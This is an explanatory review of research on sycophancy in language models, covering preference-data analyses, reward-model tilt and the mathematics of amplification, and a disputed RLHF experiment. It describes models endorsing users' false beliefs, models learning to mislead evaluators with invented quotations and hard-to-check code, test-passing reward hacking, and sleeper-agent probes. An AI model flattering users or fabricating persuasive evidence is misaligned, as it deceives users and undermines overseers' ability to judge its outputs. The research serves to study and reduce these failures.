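Agreement is also often the right response. If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for a recipe, one without meat suits their preferences better and isn't sycophantic. An answer may also agree with a belief that is true. Including truthfulness in the regression should account for such cases, but only as far as GPT-4 could recognise the truth. If users were usually right and GPT-4 missed some of the errors in the answers, the regression would attribute to agreement some of the raters' preference for accuracy.

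### Agreement with right and wrong claims

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta reanalysed the same dataset with this problem in mind in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a newer language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and, separately, how far each answer went along with it. In tests, the model's judgments matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The team also examined two newer datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public comparing answers from different models, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

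The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
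| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Part of the agreement effect that Sharma and colleagues found was therefore probably a reasonable preference for answers that confirm something true. The gap in HH-RLHF also shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes of the user's claim rose.

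The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes rose. The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the bias depends heavily on who the raters are, what they rate and what instructions they have.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally prefer agreement. The evidence supports that conclusion, but the types of claim they highlight do not include false factual claims, such as the one about the Great Wall. They also point out that a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from ratings that are each reasonable. If most users' claims are valid, raters will often be right to prefer the answer that agrees, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good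 in general. They did not test this by training a reward model on the ratings.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of social sycophancy, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two did not differ in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. On this evidence, raters rewarded a gentle manner, but there is no sign that they rewarded accepting a doubtful premise.

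### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

Ordinary conversations contain few clear cases of a user being wrong, so Sharma and colleagues built their own from 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health myths and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level included "sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

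In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and the replies were of three kinds. A bare correction was one short sentence, such as "That seems wrong to me." An explained correction was a paragraph on why the user was mistaken. A sycophantic reply was a paragraph that argued for the misconception. Every comparison in this experiment was a mixed pair, meaning that one answer endorsed the user's false belief and the other corrected it.

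The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. But the bare correction gives no reasons, and a reward model might well score it lower for that reason. The explained correction is a fairer comparison. It usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but at the hardest level the sycophantic reply scored higher for roughly 15 of the 33 misconceptions (45%).

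The sycophantic replies also had an advantage in how they were chosen. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections. They wanted to know how well reviewers would cope with a highly capable sycophantic model, so the result applies more to that situation than to what assistants wrote in 2023.

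Some of the hardest items are also debatable, because the difficulty levels sort claims by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true. The hardest level includes "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking", and for an item like this, it isn't clear that the reward model made a mistake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions in their set may be true, and they recommend a larger and better-checked set for a definitive test.

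Five crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic reply with the explained correction for each misconception, making 1,330 comparisons in all. They preferred the correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These crowdworkers had not stated the belief themselves, so the sycophantic reply did not flatter them. The researchers had also told them not to look anything up, so they had to choose between two well-written paragraphs with opposite conclusions using only their own knowledge. Their mistakes show how hard it is to tell the truth from a good argument, not that people want a machine to agree with them. This matters for any remedy, because time and a search engine would help raters who cannot tell which answer is true, but might do little for those who enjoy being told they are right.

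If raters often reward agreement with a mistake because they share it, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF. It should be weaker when a stranger rates them, as in the misconception test. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the question and to a stranger. Sharma and colleagues' two analyses can't settle it because they used different questions and answers.

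### What the reward model did to sycophancy

A bias in the ratings affects a model's behaviour only if training passes it on. Sharma and colleagues investigated this with best-of-N selection. They drew up to 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. Anthropic had trained that reward model partly on the HH-RLHF ratings. If it had given higher scores to every kind of sycophancy, choosing from more replies should have made each kind more common.

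Feedback on arguments became more sycophantic, but the selected replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, sycophantic feedback increased again, and this time so did repeated misattributions. In an older model with 52 billion parameters, sycophantic feedback also increased, as did the adoption of wrong answers, while misattributions showed no clear trend.

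Mixed results are unsurprising if the reward model's scores are higher for both truth and agreement. On a question of fact, an accurate answer can score higher than an agreeable one. When someone asks for comments on their own argument, there is often no single correct verdict, so rewarding accuracy does less to prevent sycophancy.

The researchers also tested the same reward model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asked for accuracy and told the assistant to ignore any misconceptions. With this addition, the reward model selected less sycophantic replies. It had evidently learned something about the difference between truth and agreement that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

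In the misconception test, the researchers drew 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have found a truthful reply among them about three times in four, but the Claude 2 reward model chose a truthful one about one time in four. This was still better than using the sycophantic model's replies without selection.

Bai and colleagues found that training on these ratings also improved their larger models' scores on TruthfulQA. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the raters mainly taught models to repeat popular errors.

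### Was the sycophancy there before the ratings?

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contributed. No one chooses between two outputs in those stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers.

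A model could learn to agree with users just by imitating its pretraining text. People who reply to a strong opinion on a forum often share it, so agreement is a good prediction of the reply. Ethan Perez and colleagues offered this explanation in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test, a user gave a short biography that revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the model to choose between two positions. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already sided with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

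The blogger nostalgebraist found this surprising and in 2023 repeated the language-research part of the test on OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining. One of them, davinci, sided with the user about 54% of the time (chance would be 50%), and the larger base models were not more sycophantic than the smaller ones. Only some later models, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, clearly took the user's side. Perez replied that Anthropic's "pretrained" models had not already been trained as polite assistants, which could have explained the difference. Also in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction training.

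Yao and colleagues argue that much of the wider disagreement arises because researchers have used one word for two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a remark such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

They measured how far a remark shifted the model's probabilities as well as how often it changed the answer. Suppose one model gives the correct option 60% and the wrong one 20%, a ratio of three to one. A remark that divides this ratio by three makes the two options equally likely. If another model starts at 98% and 1%, the same reduction still leaves the correct option more than thirty times as likely, so the answer stays the same. Finished assistants give their answers much higher probabilities than base models do,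 so they may change fewer answers without being any less open to influence.

When the remark came first, every base model moved towards the option the remark named, and moved further when the speaker was a professor than when the speaker was a stranger with a record of mistakes. This tendency must come from pretraining. But part of it has little to do with deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

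The results were different when the user objected after the answer, saying only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and many of these assistants also gave up some they had held firmly. This behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models, but in the OLMo 2 family it increased at every stage.

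The distinction does not explain why Perez and nostalgebraist disagreed, since both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran the same kind of test on three recent open models and found that the base versions agreed with the user about 72% of the time, which is closer to Perez's result than to nostalgebraist's. This may be because recent pretraining text contains a lot of writing by chatbots, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

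Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in these models in three ways at every stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came during a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify and used no human ratings.

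Automated judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Some of these criteria rewarded answers for validating the user's views. The models trained this way agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose 20 values that were likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

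The title of Yang and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. Their models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and many of the sample answers used in fine-tuning came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training. Human ratings may have made those answers more agreeable, and the smaller models could then have learned to imitate them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. They also found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the preference data did favour it. Even if preference training leaves sycophancy unchanged, the ratings have failed to correct it. Sharma and colleagues made much the same point about Claude 2, arguing that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out.

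## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

Anthropic's raters favoured agreeable answers only slightly, and training on their choices made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. Shapira and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proved what determines whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. Their results also explain how raters' slight preference can become a strong tendency in a model. Here, as in their work, sycophancy means only endorsing a user's false belief.

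The analysis starts with the model as it is just before preference training. Shapira and colleagues call this the base policy, but "starting model" is less confusing because the model has usually had supervised fine-tuning already. Yang and colleagues found that much of a model's sycophancy may be present by then. The mathematics describes what preference training does to that sycophancy, whatever its origin.

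### From a 60% preference to a 76% habit

Preference training tries to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting model. If it strikes that balance perfectly, the result has an exact form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here exp(t) means e^t, β is the optimisation pressure, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training only changes how likely the model is to give each answer it could already give, depending on that answer's reward.

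Suppose a user says that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon. The starting model endorses the myth in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. When raters compare an endorsing answer with a correcting one (a mixed pair), they prefer the endorsing one 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all endorsing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another.

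Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% chance of winning means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At β = 1, each endorsing answer gets exp(0.405) = 1.5 times the weight of a correcting one. Out of 100 answers, the 30 that endorse the myth count as 45, while the 70 corrections still count as 70. The new rate of endorsement is 45 out of 115, or 39.1%. At β = 5, the weight is 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the rate is 76.5%.

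| Optimisation pressure | If the model starts at 30% | If the model starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 39.1% | 1.5% |
| β = 5 | 76.5% | 7.1% |
| β = 10 | 96.1% | 36.8% |
| Best-of-4 | 76.0% | 3.9% |

The raters were split 60 to 40, but nothing in the objective makes the model stop at 60%. As the pressure grows, it moves towards endorsing the myth every time. (The values of β have no absolute meaning. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a β of 5 may be strong for one reward model and weak for another.)

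Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer scores highest, not on how far ahead it is. With four draws, the reward model picks an endorsing answer whenever there is at least one, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76.0% of the time. The result would be the same if raters preferred the endorsing answer in only 51% of mixed pairs. Real rewards vary within each group, so a good correction will often outscore a poor endorsement, which weakens the effect.

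### What decides the direction

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem drops the assumption of equal rewards. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then for any prompt:

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger weights than the others, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. Sycophancy rises overall if the right-hand side is positive when averaged over prompts that convey false beliefs. The theorem holds for any trait that can be scored, so A could instead measure how confident an answer sounds or how long it is.

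Because A is either 0 or 1, the same result can take a more readable form:

change = p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of endorsing and correcting answers at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights in the two groups. In the Great Wall example at β = 1, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15 ≈ 0.091, which is the rise of 9.1 percentage points from 30% to 39.1%.

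A model that is already sure of the answer barely moves because the product p₁ × p₀ is small. It is 0.21 for a model that endorses the myth 30% of the time, but only about 0.01 for one that does so 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence "effectively eliminates" the amplification, which is true under weak pressure. But the odds of endorsement grow by the same factor wherever the model starts, so enough pressure can still turn a rare answer into a common one, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. Even for the model that starts at 1%, best-of-100 would find an endorsing answer 63% of the time.

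The product is also small for a model that nearly always agrees, such as SmolLM3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested. SmolLM3 sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time before preference training, and the rate stayed there afterwards. The push that takes a model from 30% to 39.1% would have taken this one only to 94.4%, so a fairly strong push can produce only a small change in percentage points. This cannot explain all of their findings, though, because sycophancy fell during preference training in four of their nine comparisons. The mathematics can account for those four only if the less sycophantic answers received higher rewards.

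When pressure is weak (small β), sycophancy rises if the reward tilt is positive, meaning that the reward model scores endorsing answers above correcting ones on average. This is because exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward for small β, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average rewards. With several prompts, those where the starting model is about equally likely to endorse or correct have more influence on the result.

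Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter more than the group averages. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, multiplies an answer's original probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median half as likely. This formula describes the real procedure exactly, unlike the one for training.

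### Why a majority of raters is not enough

In RLHF, the reward tilt comes from raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues trace it only to mixed pairs, which contain one correction and one endorsement. If raters compare two corrections, their choice affects which correction scores higher but gives no information about whether corrections as a group should score above endorsements.

The bias statistic B summarises the mixed pairs for a prompt. It is the average, over those pairs, of the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing answer. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of zero, 60% gives 0.405, and 1% gives −4.6. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference in reward between its two answers, so B exactly equals the reward tilt.

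The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer the sycophantic answer more than half the time. Suppose the starting model has one way of endorsing the Great Wall myth and ten equally common ways of correcting it. The endorsing answer wins 60% of its comparisons against nine of the corrections, but only 1% against the tenth, which is especially clear. On average, raters prefer the endorsing answer 54% of the time. But the log-odds are 0.405 for each of the nine corrections and −4.6 for the tenth, which average −0.09, so B is negative and sycophancy falls. At β = 1, the rate of endorsement drops from 30% to about 4%, because the tenth correction now makes up 91% of the model's answers.

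In Shapira and colleagues' own proof, the odd answer is an endorsement instead, and the outcome is quite different. Suppose there is one correction and ten equally common ways of endorsing the myth. Nine of these beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, a clumsy one, wins only 1% of the time. The average win rate is again 54%, and B is again −0.09. But sycophancy now falls only when β is below about 0.1, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At β = 1 it has risen to 36.7%, because training drops the clumsy endorsement and keeps the nine that usually win.

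So B reliably predicts the direction only under weak pressure. Under stronger pressure, a few very good answers in a group can decide the outcome, while a few very bad ones have little effect. If real training behaves at all like this, teaching the starting model to correct people well could reduce sycophancy more than removing its worst endorsements would.

Raters' choices may also not fit any single set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. B is positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards have a slightly negative tilt. They therefore prove a weaker guarantee, which holds if B is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is strict. If every probability lies between 10% and 90% and B is 0.405, the guarantee requires an average error below about 3.6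 percentage points.

### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To see how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used questions that Sharma and colleagues had assembled. In some, the user hesitantly suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on people's comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

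For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the user's false belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The models scored corrections higher on most prompts, so they had learned to reward accuracy, but not consistently enough to protect every user with a false belief.

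The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different language model, which had no instructions to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on prompts with a negative tilt.

Some of this agreement was built in, since the same reward model measured the tilt and then selected the answers. The prediction could still have failed, because answers written on instruction may not resemble spontaneous ones, and because best-of-N depends on the top scores while the tilt is an average. The test therefore supports the theory's second step, from reward to behaviour. The first step, from raters to reward, remains untested because nobody collected people's choices for these pairs of answers, so the researchers could not calculate B.

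The figure of 30 to 40% is also rough. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different conclusions. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. Agreeing with the user is also not a failure in some of their prompts. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

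Shapira and colleagues' three reward models were also fairly old and small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, but much less in the four recent ones than in an older one built on DeBERTa. The smallest of Shapira and colleagues' models is from the same family.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards over the whole set of prompts. This could happen even if most prompts tilt towards correction. The model's training may have used a reward with a different tilt from those they measured, or a minority of prompts may have outweighed the rest. Suppose a model endorses the false belief 30% of the time on the one-third of prompts with a positive tilt, and 5% of the time on the others. Training can raise the rate by up to 70 percentage points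 on the first group, but can lower it by at most 5 on the second.

### Where the idealised account breaks down

The theorems assume that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. Neither is true of real training, and optimising strongly against a reward model brings a further problem called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that as a policy's score from a reward model keeps rising, its score from a "gold" model standing in for human judgement eventually starts to fall.

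The assumption of unlimited data also leaves out the need for real models to extrapolate from one prompt to another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this extrapolation had a large effect.

Blank and colleagues studied the open model OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They had an AI judge apply Shapira and colleagues' measure of agreement to those pairs. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. When only one endorsed a true premise, it was preferred 87.3% of the time. By this measure, the data favoured agreeing with true premises and not with false ones. Even so, DPO raised the rate at which the model gave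 up correct answers under pressure from 12% to 32%.

The explanation seems to be who wrote the answers. In half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer when a user objected. Training on these pairs apparently made OLMo 3 resemble the large model in this respect too, although almost none of the pairs showed a user objecting. When the researchers trained on this half of the data with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate of giving up correct answers fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different writers, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became.

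The finding shows that counting endorsements in the mixed pairs is not enough to predict what a model will do elsewhere. No human raters helped make these pairs, so human ratings may not work the same way. The size of the rise depends on the test. When Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions with AI-written objections, they found that the same stage of OLMo 3's training raised this kind of sycophancy by only 3.3 points.

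### A penalty that blocks the rise

If the tilt causes the rise, a developer could cancel the tilt by changing the reward. To find the smallest such change, Shapira and colleagues consider every policy that endorses false beliefs no more often than the starting model, and choose the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the policy ordinary training would have produced.

There is only one such policy, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief. The size of λ follows from the formula for the change in endorsement. The penalty multiplies each endorsing answer's weight by exp(−βλ). Endorsement stays at its starting rate if the two groups then have equal average weights:

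exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, so λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training would reduce sycophancy without a penalty, so the penalty is zero. In the original Great Wall example, m₁ / m₀ is 1.5 at β = 1 and 1.5⁵ at β = 5, so λ is 0.405 in both cases, and endorsement returns to 30%.

When rewards are unequal, the right penalty depends on the training pressure, β. In the example with nine good endorsements and a clumsy one, the right penalty is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5, so a penalty chosen for lower pressure would be too weak at higher pressure.

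The penalty doesn't change the ranking within each group. Among the corrections, training still favours the ones that raters found clearest or kindest. This keeps the change minimal, but it also means that the penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. A model that endorsed the myth 30% of the time before this training will still do so afterwards.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps the average rate of sycophancy steady, but the rate can still rise on prompts with an unusually large tilt. Both versions require the developer to know which user beliefs are false, because a penalty applied to every prompt would also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. They also need an automatic detector of agreement, which the model may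 learn to fool during training.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but others have tried cruder versions. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward when choosing among up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem. With the ordinary reward, choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, but the penalty reduced this dependence. They set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb and used it only to select answers, not to train a policy.

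OpenAI used a similar idea in a commercial product, GPT-5. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a penalty for sycophancy in a reward built from a written list of qualities. The fitted reward had favoured sycophancy, even though the principles behind the judgements discouraged it. The penalty reduced the model's sensitivity to users' stated opinions but did not eliminate it.

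Penalising agreement does not correct other biases in the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift optimisation pressure to another, and notes that sycophancy and long answers tend to occur together.

Penalising answers one at a time also depends on the problem being visible in individual answers, and in OLMo 3's data it was not. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that such penalties did not help in that setting. Sycophancy stopped rising when the researchers instead penalised the model for relying on an internal signal of sycophancy as it learned which answer to prefer.

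### Would users be worse raters than strangers?

A developer might also try to reduce the bias at its source. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour an answer that endorses a false belief. Raters may think the answer is kinder to the user, even if they know the belief is false, or they may hold the belief themselves.

The second reason underlies their conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will train more sycophantic models than strangers would. Suppose one person in five believes the Great Wall myth, believers choose the answer endorsing it 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time, perhaps out of kindness. If the users who stated the myth rate the answers, the endorsing answer wins 80% of the time, and training at β = 1 raises a model's endorsement rate from 30% to 63%. If strangers rate them, the endorsing answer wins 40%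 of the time, and the same training lowers the rate to 22%.

Using strangers as raters would help much less with a popular myth. If four in five people believed it, the answer endorsing it would still win 70% of the time among strangers, and sycophancy would rise no matter who did the rating. Changing the raters also wouldn't do much about bias that comes from kindness, because raters can be kind without sharing the belief.

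The question matters in practice because developers do train on users' ratings of their own conversations. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly, and existing data give it only uncertain support. The Chatbot Arena voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers all wrote their own prompts, but in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis only the Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Something other than writing the prompts must explain that difference. Perhaps Arena voters more often asked about things they cared about.

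## A disputed experiment: does RLHF teach models to convince people of wrong answers?

Besides endorsing a user's false beliefs, a model might win approval for its own mistakes by making them harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in a widely cited experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on imperfect rewards and then paid people to judge the outputs. People approved of more outputs after the training, although the models had hardly become more accurate. Other researchers later found serious faults in the set-up, and the two teams disagree about what the result means.

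### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles. The model received a question with two possible answers, chose one and wrote a short argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with tests for checking solutions. The models had about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first taught them the format with sample outputs, then trained them by reinforcement learning.

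The three settings used different sources of reward. In one reading setting, the reward came from a model trained on labelled arguments about QuALITY questions. In the other, it came from a model of general preferences trained on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming setting, a solution received a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The people who later judged the outputs had supplied none of these rewards. Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and editors, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the full story. Ten programmers, mostly students, judged the code. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues paid the reviewers for correct judgements and didn't tell them which model had produced an output. They had also dropped ten of the 45 people first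 hired for reading and ten of the 20 hired for programming, mainly for carelessness, cheating or agreeing blindly with the model. The remaining reviewers were therefore probably more careful than many paid raters.

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers judge correct, rose much more.

| Task | Source of the reward | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
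|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

About half of the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false approval rate adds about 12 points to overall approval. Most of the extra approval on the reading task must therefore have gone to wrong answers.

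Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading settings, and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is statistically weaker because it comes from only ten evaluators and barely passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049).

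As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing the correct answer or, in the programming benchmark, for passing every test. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this training didn't improve the arguments, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make mistakes much more convincing when the reward depends on actual correctness.

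### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own case. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, or quote irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their logical gaps were subtler. Its invented evidence also became more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted the wrong answer, citing the statistics as a reason. In other cases the model picked real fragments of the story that seemed to support the wrong answer, which would have misled even an evaluator who looked them up.

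In one of the programming problems, each customer in a cinema queue pays for a 25-ruble ticket with a note worth 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must decide whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained model's solution referred to the previous two customers without checking that there were two. Experienced programmers look for this kind of error, and the evaluators caught it. The trained model's solution was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote.

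Evaluators had to rely on tests partly because the trained model's faulty programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and a person with ten minutes also writes a few easy tests.

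### A detector that worked only on planted deception

Even if reviewers cannot spot a misleading answer by reading it, a developer might hope to find signs of it in the model's internal activity. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had done this for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. They used a probe, a simple detector that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text.

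To build the probe, they wrote two versions of an exchange in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, one ending in yes and the other in no. The difference between the model's internal activity in the two versions defines a direction. The probe scores a new output by how far the model's activity lies along that direction. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%, the probe scored 99.3% at telling the sleeper agent's faulty programs from its sound ones.

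Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on their own trained model. They added a small neural network to the probe and searched through many settings, but the probe did little better than guessing. They concluded that an approach that works against planted deception may not work against misleading behaviour that arises by accident.

The probe probably worked on sleeper agents because a trigger switches them between two modes, and the probe can succeed by recognising the mode. Wen and colleagues' training did not create such a switch. Their model may write correct and incorrect answers in much the same way, without representing that a particular answer is wrong. If so, the probe had no such representation to detect, and a better probe would fail too. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from one in which the model did represent its errors and the probe failed to detect them.

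### What the code revealed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to build on the experiment. As they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they ran the released code for the reading task and at first got the same result, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

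Chandna and colleagues found the likely cause in the code, which cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model could process about 4,000. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions. It classified 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

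The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check quotations. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could still make arguments sound more convincing, so it is hardly surprising that the model in training learned to invent evidence.

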